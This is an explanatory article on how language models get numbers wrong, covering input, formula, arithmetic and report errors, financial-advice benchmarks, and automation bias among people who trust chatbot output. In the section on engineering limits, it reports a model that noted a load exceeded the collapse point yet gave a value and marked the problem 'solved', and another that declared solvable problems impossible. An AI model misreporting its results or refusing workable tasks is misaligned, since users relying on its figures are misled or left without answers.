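# Detecting confident arithmetic errors in language models when users lack domain expertise

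## The problem and the four places a number can go wrong

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them to calculate mortgage payments, tax bills and betting probabilities. In a survey of 4,000 people about their financial health by the data company JD Power, 40% had used AI in the previous three months to help manage their money, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). Chatbots write fluent, orderly prose whether their numbers are right or wrong. Someone who knows the field will often spot a wrong figure, but other users have little to judge it by except the prose.

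A bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.50 on a home win, 4.20 on a draw and 7.00 on an away win in a football match, and a user asks a chatbot what probabilities these odds imply. One reply might be, "After converting the odds and removing the bookmaker's margin, the chances are 55.8% for a home win, 26.8% for a draw and 17.4% for an away win." Another might be, "Once you take out the bookmaker's margin, the odds imply a 63.6% chance of a home win, 22.7% of a draw and 13.6% of an away win." Only the second is right. Both replies make the home win most likely and the away win least likely, and both allow for the margin, which is the share of stakes the bookmaker expects to keep. A reader who adds up the percentages gets 100.0 for the wrong reply and, because of rounding, 99.9 for the right one.

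Decimal odds state the total that a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake. Timeform's *Understanding Decimal Odds*, a guide from the betting trade, gives the rule as stake times odds, so £10 on the draw at 4.20 would return £42, of which £32 is profit. Decimal odds are always above 1 because a winning bet returns the stake as well as the winnings. They also describe a probability, but Sporting Life's *Understanding Decimal Odds* explains that bookmakers set the odds to leave themselves a small profit, and the conversion has to allow for that. A reader can follow all of this and still not know whether odds of 1.50 mean a probability of 56% or 64%. That reader is a non-expert user, meaning someone who can follow simple sums but does not know the field well enough to tell a plausible answer from a right one. Whether someone is a non-expert user depends on the field, so a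 heart surgeon may well be one when the question is about football odds.

### How a chatbot arrives at a figure

Without other help, a language model answers an arithmetic question as it answers any other, by producing text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. It ran two computations in parallel, one for the approximate total and one for the last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

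That mismatch matters for worked steps, the step-by-step solution that a model shows with its answer. They are useful because a reader can check them line by line, but they are weaker evidence of how the model produced the figure, since they are more text from the same model.

The other help is a tool call, in which the model sends the calculation to a calculator or a program. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this sort for doctors' formulas. A language model reads the patient's notes and fills in a form: male, 87 years old, 48 kg, creatinine 1.4. An ordinary program then works out (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) and returns 25.24, a measure of kidney function. The program will do that arithmetic correctly every time, but the result can still be wrong if the form has a wrong entry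 or the program has the wrong formula.

### Four places for a mistake

The inputs are the facts and figures that go into a calculation. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, which could lead a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Which? had included that error on purpose, but a model can also supply a wrong input itself. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, also from Which?, reports that ChatGPT gave £85,000 as the amount of savings a state-backed scheme protects if a bank fails, months after the limit had risen to £120,000. ChatGPT repeated the old limit when asked again, and gave the right one only after the writer demanded the source.

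A set-up error comes from using the wrong formula or rule, or from misreading the question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference. For a round pond with a radius of three metres, that mistake gives 28.3 metres of fencing instead of 18.8, even though the multiplication is correct. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), a manual review of models' failures found that set-up errors were the most common kind. They included misreading percentages and words like "double". The wrong reply about the football match is also a set-up error, because its arithmetic is correct but it uses a rule meant for odds that exclude the stake.

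An arithmetic error, in the narrow sense, is a wrong result from the right inputs and the right formula. The result may not look odd on its own, as in these two examples. In the same Arabic study, a model added 175, 140 and 280 and got 695 instead of 595. In *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), an older test of medical calculation, a model used the right cholesterol formula and the patient's correct values, 215 − 10 − 385/5, but answered 142 instead of 128.

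The last place a number can go wrong is the report, the figure that the user reads and acts on. A model can reach the right result and then state a different one, and *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies this failure separately. For example, the steps of a loan calculation might end at £412 a month while the closing sentence gives £421, or a recipe conversion might correctly reach 250 grams but be reported as 250 ounces.

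Other researchers classify errors in nearly the same way. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) marks the formula, the extracted values, the calculation and the final answer separately, and counts a case as right only if all four are right. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) sorts mistakes into false premises, false rules, calculator errors and format errors. The categories can be hard to separate, mostly because of units. A unit misread from the question is best treated as an input error, a conversion missing from the formula as a set-up error, and a wrong unit on a correct result as a report error. One mistake can also lead to another. A model that starts from the wrong formula will probably look for the wrong inputs, so *MedCalc-Bench* counts only the earliest error in each answer.

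Separating these kinds of mistake matters because fixing one can leave the others in place. Wang and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write code for its calculations instead of doing them in prose. Arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 91, but formula errors went from 757 to 776 and wrongly extracted values rose from 301 to 416. That model is weak by current standards, but the pattern also appears in newer systems. Zhong and colleagues used much stronger models and programs for all the arithmetic, and still had 146 wrong answers in 1,100 cases. In 80 of them, at least one input was wrong. The other 66 had the right inputs but failed later, through rules, units, rounding or the form of the answer. In one, the program multiplied correctly but used the wrong drug's conversion factor because it had found the word "cortisone" inside "hydrocortisone". It returned a dose of 4.89 mg,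 while the reference answer was 6.029 mg.

### What an expert notices

Experts have a sense of what the answer could be before they work it out. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a 1966 experiment that used a puzzle about a board sawn in two. One piece is two-thirds as long as the whole board, and the other is four feet longer than the first. Experts quickly saw that no such board exists, because the second piece can only be a third of the whole. Some students solved the equation and gave a negative length.

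Experts also know which formula applies. The National Research Council calls such knowledge "conditionalized", meaning that it includes the circumstances in which it is useful, and observes that textbooks are much better at stating laws than at explaining when to use them. A non-expert who looks up a formula for converting odds can have trouble knowing whether it applies, because the right formula depends on whether the odds include the stake, and the formula itself doesn't specify this.

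Memory can also help an expert notice a wrong number. In a well-known chess experiment, players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and tried to rebuild it. A master placed 16 pieces correctly, a good player 8 and a novice 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only two or three correctly. The master's advantage came from having seen many real games. Similarly, someone who prices football matches for a living has seen many favourites at 1.50, and would probably doubt 55.8% before doing any calculation.

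Small studies of people using chatbots are consistent with this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. Wrong numbers were often close to the truth. Two users picked the reply with the most mistakes, while another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), which observed people taking a test with an AI assistant, experts used the assistant mainly as a sanity check and were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements. Novices turned to it when they were unsure and therefore least able to judge its replies.

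Pawan Jain, a finance professor, draws the practical conclusion in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. An obvious failure is the safe kind, because the user notices it and asks someone else. A fluent wrong answer gives no such prompt, and with money the consequences may take years to appear. Practice alone is unlikely to close the gap. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss hard reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. People who never learned whether their answers were right came round to an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and to an always-right one 38% of the time, a gap that the experimenters treat as no difference. (The pull of automated advice in general, known as automation bias, is a further problem.)

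### What a non-expert can check unaided

| Where the number goes wrong | What a non-expert can check unaided | What needs outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Figures the user supplied, such as the odds on the betting slip | Figures the model supplied, and any limit or rate that may have changed |
| Set-up | Whether the result is possible at all | Whether the formula fits the question |
| Arithmetic | Each worked step, with a calculator | Nothing further, as long as the reply shows its steps |
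| Report | Whether the final figure and unit match the last step | Which unit or rounding the field expects |

Outside knowledge is sometimes easy to get. A user can check the ISA limit on an official web page in a minute, but one who typed £25,000 in good faith has no reason to look. Set-up errors are harder to catch, because a user could redo every sum behind the wrong football reply and find no mistake. The remaining check is whether the result breaks a condition that every right answer must meet, as a negative length does, but this catches only some wrong formulas. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) similarly concludes from students' own accounts that they can look up an invented reference but don't notice flawed reasoning, because detecting it takes knowledge of the subject.

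There is little direct evidence on how well laypeople perform these checks, and some of it fits poorly with the table. Wang and colleagues had experts and non-experts mark the same 46 medical calculations. The two groups agreed 91.3% of the time on whether the final answer was right. As expected, they agreed less often on the formula than experts did with each other (72.3% against 84.8%). But the gap was wider on the arithmetic (66.6% against 89.1%), which non-experts should find easiest to check. When the markers instead named the types of error in each answer, experts and non-experts agreed on arithmetic errors 95.7% of the time. A sample of 46 is too small to settle which arithmetic figure to believe, but the lower one suggests that people who are able to check a sum may still check it incorrectly.

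### Who has to act

The user has a single answer, a calculator and perhaps a search engine, and has to decide whether to rely on the number now.

The builder of a product has more options, such as routing calculations to a program, taking tax limits from a maintained list instead of the model's training data, and choosing which steps appear on the screen. But the builder cannot easily tell which users need help. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, novices wrote longer questions with more jargon than experts did, often because they had copied the exam's wording. A system that guessed expertise from phrasing could therefore mistake a novice for an expert and reply in terse technical language.

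To judge whether a safeguard works, the evaluator needs a set of cases with known answers and must decide what to mark. That decision can change the result substantially. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 62.7% on medical calculations when only the final figure was marked, with a tolerance of 5%. After Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, tightened the tolerance and marked every step, the same model scored 43.6%.

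## How language models get numbers wrong, and how often

Arithmetic errors are the easiest of the four kinds to study, because each sum has one right answer and a program can mark thousands of replies. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested seven AI systems on adding two random whole numbers of equal length. The systems got 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. The marking was generous enough to pass the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" when the right total was 1234.

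One of the seven models could run code. The accuracy of the other six fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Household sums are much shorter, but long sums produce enough mistakes to sort into types.

### Slipped columns and missed carries

Schools teach students to add two numbers by lining them up, adding each column from the right, and carrying a 1 whenever a column totals 10 or more. Most of the wrong totals looked like the result of one of two mistakes in applying this method.

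| Sum | Right answer | Wrong answer | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555,555 + 123,456 | 679,011 | 5,679,006 | Misalignment: the first number moved one place to the left |
| 10 + 19 | 29 | 39 | Close carry: the units made 9, and the model carried anyway |
| 11 + 19 | 30 | 20 | Close carry: the units made 10, and the model did not carry |

In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment only if at least the first six digits of the reply matched a sum computed with the columns shifted, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. A close-carry error happens where a column adds up to 9, the largest total that doesn't carry, or 10, the smallest that does.

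Misaligned numbers and close carries together accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Misalignment tends to spoil the whole total, often making it about ten or a thousand times too big, which a reader could catch with a rough estimate. Close-carry errors are harder to spot because they usually change very few digits, and a bill of £7,349 looks as plausible as one of £7,249.

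Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model splits up numbers. Language models handle text in chunks called tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers from the left into tokens of up to three digits, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567, which gives every group a fixed place value. In GPT-5's grouping, the token 456 stands for 456 tens in 1234567 but 456 units in 123456. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end.

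The size of the misalignments is further evidence that digit grouping contributes to them. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to group digits in threes, most often misaligned numbers by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, process digits one at a time and most often misaligned numbers by one place. Grouping can't be the only cause, though, because the models that process digits one at a time made more misalignment errors overall.

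Close-carry errors looked more like independent random errors. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of going wrong at every close carry, whatever happened at the earlier ones. Its chance of getting all *n* close carries in a sum right is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15. If *p* were 2%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the model would get that sum right 0.98^15, or 74%, of the time. It would be right 96% of the time on 10-digit numbers, which have about two close carries, and 67% of the time on 100-digit numbers, which have about 20.

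To test this, Bie and colleagues used only sums with exactly 15 close carries, chose the *p* that matched each model's error rate, and looked at where the first carry error occurred. The formula predicted the pattern well for Gemma 3 but less well for several other models, which were more reliable at the last close carry than it predicted.

The same reasoning suggests why a long everyday calculation is riskier than a single sum. If a model worked through a 30-year mortgage month by month, with a 0.1% chance of error each month, it would finish all 360 months without a mistake only about 70% of the time.

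### Why carries go wrong

People add from the right, so they know each carry before they need it, but a language model writes its answer from the left. If it writes the total straight away, it has to write the first digit before it has written anything for the columns that might carry into it.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that what happens at that moment is "noisy quantisation". They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their central idea is the "carry potential", a measure of how strongly the columns to the right push towards a carry.

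For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, which makes the hundreds digit 6 and the total 651. On this account, the model forms a slightly imprecise estimate of 1.51 and rounds it down. If the estimate drifts to 1.45, the carry is still 1 and the answer is right.

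In 145 + 232 + 121, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 8, so the carry potential into the hundreds is 0.98 and the true carry is 0. The correct total is 498. If the model's estimate of the carry potential is too high by only 0.03, at 1.01, the model carries a 1 and writes 598.

Wen and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let δ be the part of the carry potential after the decimal point, σ the typical size of the blur, and Q(x) the chance that a normally distributed error is more than x standard deviations above its average. Then:

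P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

The first term is the risk of losing a carry, and the second is the risk of adding a false one. The researchers estimated σ at about 0.05 for their ten-digit sums. At that level of blur, a potential of 0.98 would give a wrong carry about 34% of the time, and a potential of 1.51 almost never would. Short sums like these two probably involve less blur, so the 34% is an illustration of the formula, not a forecast for three-digit sums.

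Errors were common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare halfway between, roughly as the formula predicts, and the curve accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity along the direction that seemed to represent the carry. The digit changed as they expected, and a smaller change in activity was enough when the potential was near a whole number. This is better evidence than a matching curve because it suggests that this internal quantity helps determine the digit.

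The account also fits the Google results, which came from different and much larger models. The close carries are column totals of 9, which put the carry potential just below 1, and totals of 10, which put it at 1 or just above. The account explains only this kind of slip, however, and does little to explain misalignment.

### The right size with the wrong digits

In October 2026, for *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had to complete a line such as "99 × 55 =" without showing any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the problems right, and Llama 3.2 3B got 25.0%. We can infer little from these rates about current chatbots, which are far larger and can work in steps or use a tool.

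When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by an average of 1.1% of the true value. For 99 × 55, which is 5,445, an error of that size would be about 60. In the football example, it would turn a 63.6% chance of a home win into 62.9% or 64.3%. Either figure would look plausible, and a rough estimate would not catch the error.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits also followed a pattern. In the tens column, 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong digits matched the right digit in being odd or even. Random wrong digits would match about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits do. When the right answer was 5,445, for example, the model was much more likely to write 5,425 or 5,465 than 5,435 or 5,455. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, which looks more like a carry problem.

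A possible reason lies in how models represent numbers. Bolton and colleagues draw on a 2024 finding by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues that language models represent numbers partly through repeating waves of different lengths. Similarly, a clock's hour hand gives the rough time and its minute hand gives the detail, so someone who misreads the minute hand can still get the hour right. In a language model, the longer waves help fix the approximate size of an answer, and the shorter ones help with features that repeat, such as whether a number is odd or even.

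In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a related structure, a helix, which combines steady growth with repetition, like a spiral staircase. Anthropic's study of 36 + 59 is also consistent with this, since it found separate computations for size and last digit. If the computation for size works but the one for exact digits fails, the result is a plausible number that is slightly wrong.

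However, the odd-and-even pattern may be limited to one family of models. It was weaker in a smaller Qwen3.5 model (69.5%) and absent from Llama and Gemma. Those two were so inaccurate that they may often have been guessing, so the comparison does not show whether they represent numbers differently.

Noisy quantisation did not extend to multiplication, although Bolton and colleagues had expected it to because long multiplication ends in a series of additions. When they fitted the curve to two-digit multiplications, it predicted the errors worse than a flat line. One likely reason is that multiplication can involve much larger carries. The carry potential stays below 3 when three numbers are added, but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. A model also has to produce several partial products and combine them, so a mistake at one stage can hide the error pattern from another. Accuracy still generally fell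 as the number of carries rose.

Larger models also fail at multiplication if the numbers are long enough. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, scored difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. On this scale, 40 × 60 scores 8 and 47 × 36 scores 16. Accuracy often came close to zero above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers with no zeros. They presented the same problems as text, images and audio, and in separate checks the models recognized the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. When a model multiplies figures from a clear photograph of a bill and gets the wrong product, it is therefore more likely to have miscalculated than to have misread the figures.

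### Newer models and tools

*AI-rithmetic* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are now available. Chatbots also now often hand larger calculations to a program, which removes most pure arithmetic errors. In the Google test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short program to add the numbers, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly on long sums.

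Even with the tool, the model made some mistakes, which Bie and colleagues traced to two causes. Sometimes the model skipped the tool and wrote a total itself. At other times it ran the program but copied the result incorrectly, which is a report error. Both are possible because the tool runs only when the model calls it, and the model still writes the reply.

A test from October 2026 found that the newest models can calculate precisely but can still go wrong. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. Some problems specified a load or speed at which the beam would already have collapsed or the disk burst. The models should have declined these, because at least one of the requested values did not exist. In separate questions, the researchers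 asked only for the limit itself. Each model's typical error was at most 0.014%, without the Python tool that was available in a separate variant of the test.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 38 possible problems in the main set and rejected all 38 impossible ones. The slightly older Claude Opus 5 also solved every possible problem but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams. In one case, the load was about 30% beyond the point of collapse. Opus 5 wrote that the load was too great, but still gave a value for the beam after unloading and marked the problem "solved".

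The questions were partly to blame because they left one assumption about the beam's support unstated. Stating it helped only a little, and Opus 5 then rejected 4 of the 20. But when Yang and Wang gave it new designs and asked only whether each load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all of the impossible ones and none of the possible ones. The model could evidently judge the limit but did not reliably apply that judgement when asked for a full set of figures. A calculator would not have prevented this failure, because the model had not miscalculated the limit.

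Current models also differ greatly in accuracy. GPT-6-Luna, another of the 12 models, solved only 6 of the 38 solvable problems and wrongly declared 18 of them impossible. A user who knows only that AI has become good at mathematics can't tell whether a strong or weak model is answering.

### Questions about money

Converting the football odds takes a few short calculations, so a current model with a tool would rarely get the arithmetic wrong. The error behind the 55.8% answer was in the formula. Many everyday questions also combine simple arithmetic with complicated rules, and a test of financial questions gives some idea of how well models handle them.

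Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports how 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, answered 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) puts its customer base at more than 750 firms. These firms compete with free chatbots for the public's attention, so Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots give poor advice. That is a reason to examine the marking closely, but not to dismiss the results.

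Saturn asked each model each question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers. Its headline figures exclude one retired model. The other 17 passed 43% of the time on average, and 12% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99% of the hard questions. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, passed 61% of all questions and 33% of the hard ones.

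An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so scores fall quickly as the number of required items grows. A model that got each item right 90% of the time would pass 43% of questions with eight items, because 0.9^8 is 0.43, and only 12% of questions with twenty. These item counts are invented for illustration, but they show that a 57% failure rate does not mean 57% of the figures were wrong, and that Saturn's results are compatible with answers that are mostly right.

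Strict marking can still be reasonable for financial advice, because someone who receives a correct tax calculation but no mention of the deadline may pay a penalty. Failing an answer for leaving out a general warning is more debatable, and a reader would need to know how often that happened before treating the 43% as a measure of accuracy.

Many of the failures were not arithmetic errors. Randall reports that 18.4% of failures left out a required figure, limit or deadline and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way, so omissions made up more than half. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and out-of-date guidance for 2.3%. Arithmetic errors can be only part of the remaining 36% or so. The models also failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and required no calculation.

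An omission leaves nothing wrong on the screen, so a non-expert user would notice it only if they already knew that the missing limit or deadline existed. Invented rules are also hard to spot because they can sound just like real ones. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), which draws on coverage in the *Financial Times*, describes two cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly, and a person who followed the answer could have faced a £17,500 tax charge. In the other, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan once they move abroad.

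The free models failed 63% of the time, compared with 49% for the paid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the free models, failed 82% of the time. People who cannot afford a financial adviser are probably also less likely to pay for a chatbot, so those least able to check the answers may get the least reliable ones.

Stronger models have come out since Saturn ran its test, and they still make mistakes in financial work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* measures how well AI agents, meaning models that can carry out a task over many steps, do a financial analyst's research. On 19 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.47%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon on 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 67.85%. Even the leading agent therefore got about three in ten tasks wrong. These are professional tasks and the marking differs from Saturn's, so the scores do not measure how much consumer advice has improved.

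## Why people accept wrong numbers

People often accept an automated system's output without checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias and first studied it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

One kind of error caused by automation bias is the commission error, in which someone acts on wrong advice. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance of an away win at 17.4%. At odds of 7.00, a £1 bet would then seem to return £1.22 on average (0.174 × 7), so it looks profitable. With the correct figure of 13.6%, the same bet returns about 95p on average.

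People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The saver who typed in a £25,000 ISA allowance would make this error by paying in the full £25,000 because the advice did not correct the figure.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know about contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A user who has a calculator but doesn't check the chatbot's sum shows the weak form. One who redoes the sum, gets a different total and still uses the chatbot's figure shows the strong form, and giving that person more evidence may not help.

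### When a faulty aid is worse than none

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. In it, 120 medical students in Australia prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients the system gave correct alerts. For another three it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For the last three it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

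| Student's error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal. But when they believed the system was checking and it missed the danger, they did much worse than with no system. The experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

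Explanations of automation bias usually start with attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that the bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Many researchers used to think that it occurred only when people were doing several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify, and linked it to mental load. The prescribing experiment doesn't fit that account neatly, because longer cases and interruptions made no clear difference to the students' errors.

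The effort of checking also affects whether people accept wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and concludes that people are less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them.

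To check a converted set of odds, a user has to find the formula, make sure it applies to decimal odds and do several divisions. This takes much longer than the few seconds spent typing the question, so even a user who could do it has a reason to skip it.

### The calculator that gave wrong answers

The medical students needed to know about drugs, but *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) tested whether people notice errors in sums that require no specialist knowledge. In the first of its three studies, 240 undergraduates in Louisiana answered maths problems on a computer with an on-screen calculator. They believed they were trying out a tutoring program.

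For half the students, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems and rounded the results. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The other asked what a student paid for each of 12 credit hours if the total was $6,766, and the calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83. Some students saw the same calculations as plain arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942.

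The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the sum in again or gave the right answer despite what the calculator showed. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the first problem, 20 were suspicious, as were 8 of the 109 who used it for the second. When the program invited feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students who had the faulty calculator mentioned any suspicion.

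The problems were not too hard. Of the students with a normal calculator, 97.5% got the first one right. Students could also have spotted the error without redoing the calculation, because 4 minus 2 is 2, so the answer has to end in 2. In the football example, the wrong figure of 55.8% is about 12% below the correct 63.6%, which is roughly the size of error that most of these students missed.

The second study, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, used much larger errors. The calculator added 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old. The researchers had tried 30%, 60% and 90% in pilot tests, but only 120% made students much more suspicious. They also included two problems where the calculator's answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic, giving −9 × −7 as −63 and 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45.

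The third study repeated the second with 122 students and a reward for accuracy. The researchers promised $5 gift cards to 12 students drawn from the top 15% of performers.

| Problem, with the right answer | Study 1: 15% added | Study 2: larger errors | Study 3: larger errors and a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 = 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
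| −9 × −7 = 63 | – | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | – | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| Reported suspicion at the end | 4 of 120 (3%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

(The percentages follow from the counts. For the first two problems in Study 3, the paper prints 52.21% and 38.30%, which do not match its own counts.)

In all three studies, students with higher scores on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious of wrong answers. They were just as likely as the others to use the calculator, though, even for problems like −9 × −7.

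Concrete wording made no significant difference in the first study, when few students noticed anything. In the second, it multiplied the odds of suspicion about eightfold, and in the third the effect was larger still. Across the studies, bigger errors alone did not significantly raise suspicion. The increase came from students who saw the bigger errors in word problems. An answer of 114 is easier to recognize as wrong when it is supposed to be a grandmother's age than when it is only the result of a subtraction.

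The reward seems to have made students try harder, since their numeracy scores averaged 16.6, compared with 14.4 in the earlier studies, but it did not make them more suspicious. In the first study, the researchers delayed the calculator's answer by four seconds, hoping that students would use the time to make an estimate, but that didn't help either.

Another problem asked for −5.25², and the calculator worked normally. By convention the minus sign applies after squaring, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second study got it right. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself and then dropped the minus sign, a set-up error that a working calculator did not reveal.

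### Professionals with wrong advice

Students taking part for course credit have little reason to be careful. Doctors might do better, especially if they have learned how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that tested this in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

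Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, the usual medical resources, or both. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

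The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the bad advice may therefore have been larger than the difference between the group averages.

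The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. The prescribing experiment is better evidence on that point. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial, again with errors planted in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Its 72 physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw ratings of how accurate the advice was likely to be.

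Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a model's own mistakes. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own.

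The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them.

When the physicians thought a source supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These samples are small, and causation could run in either direction, because a physician who already found the answer attractive may have read its sources more generously.

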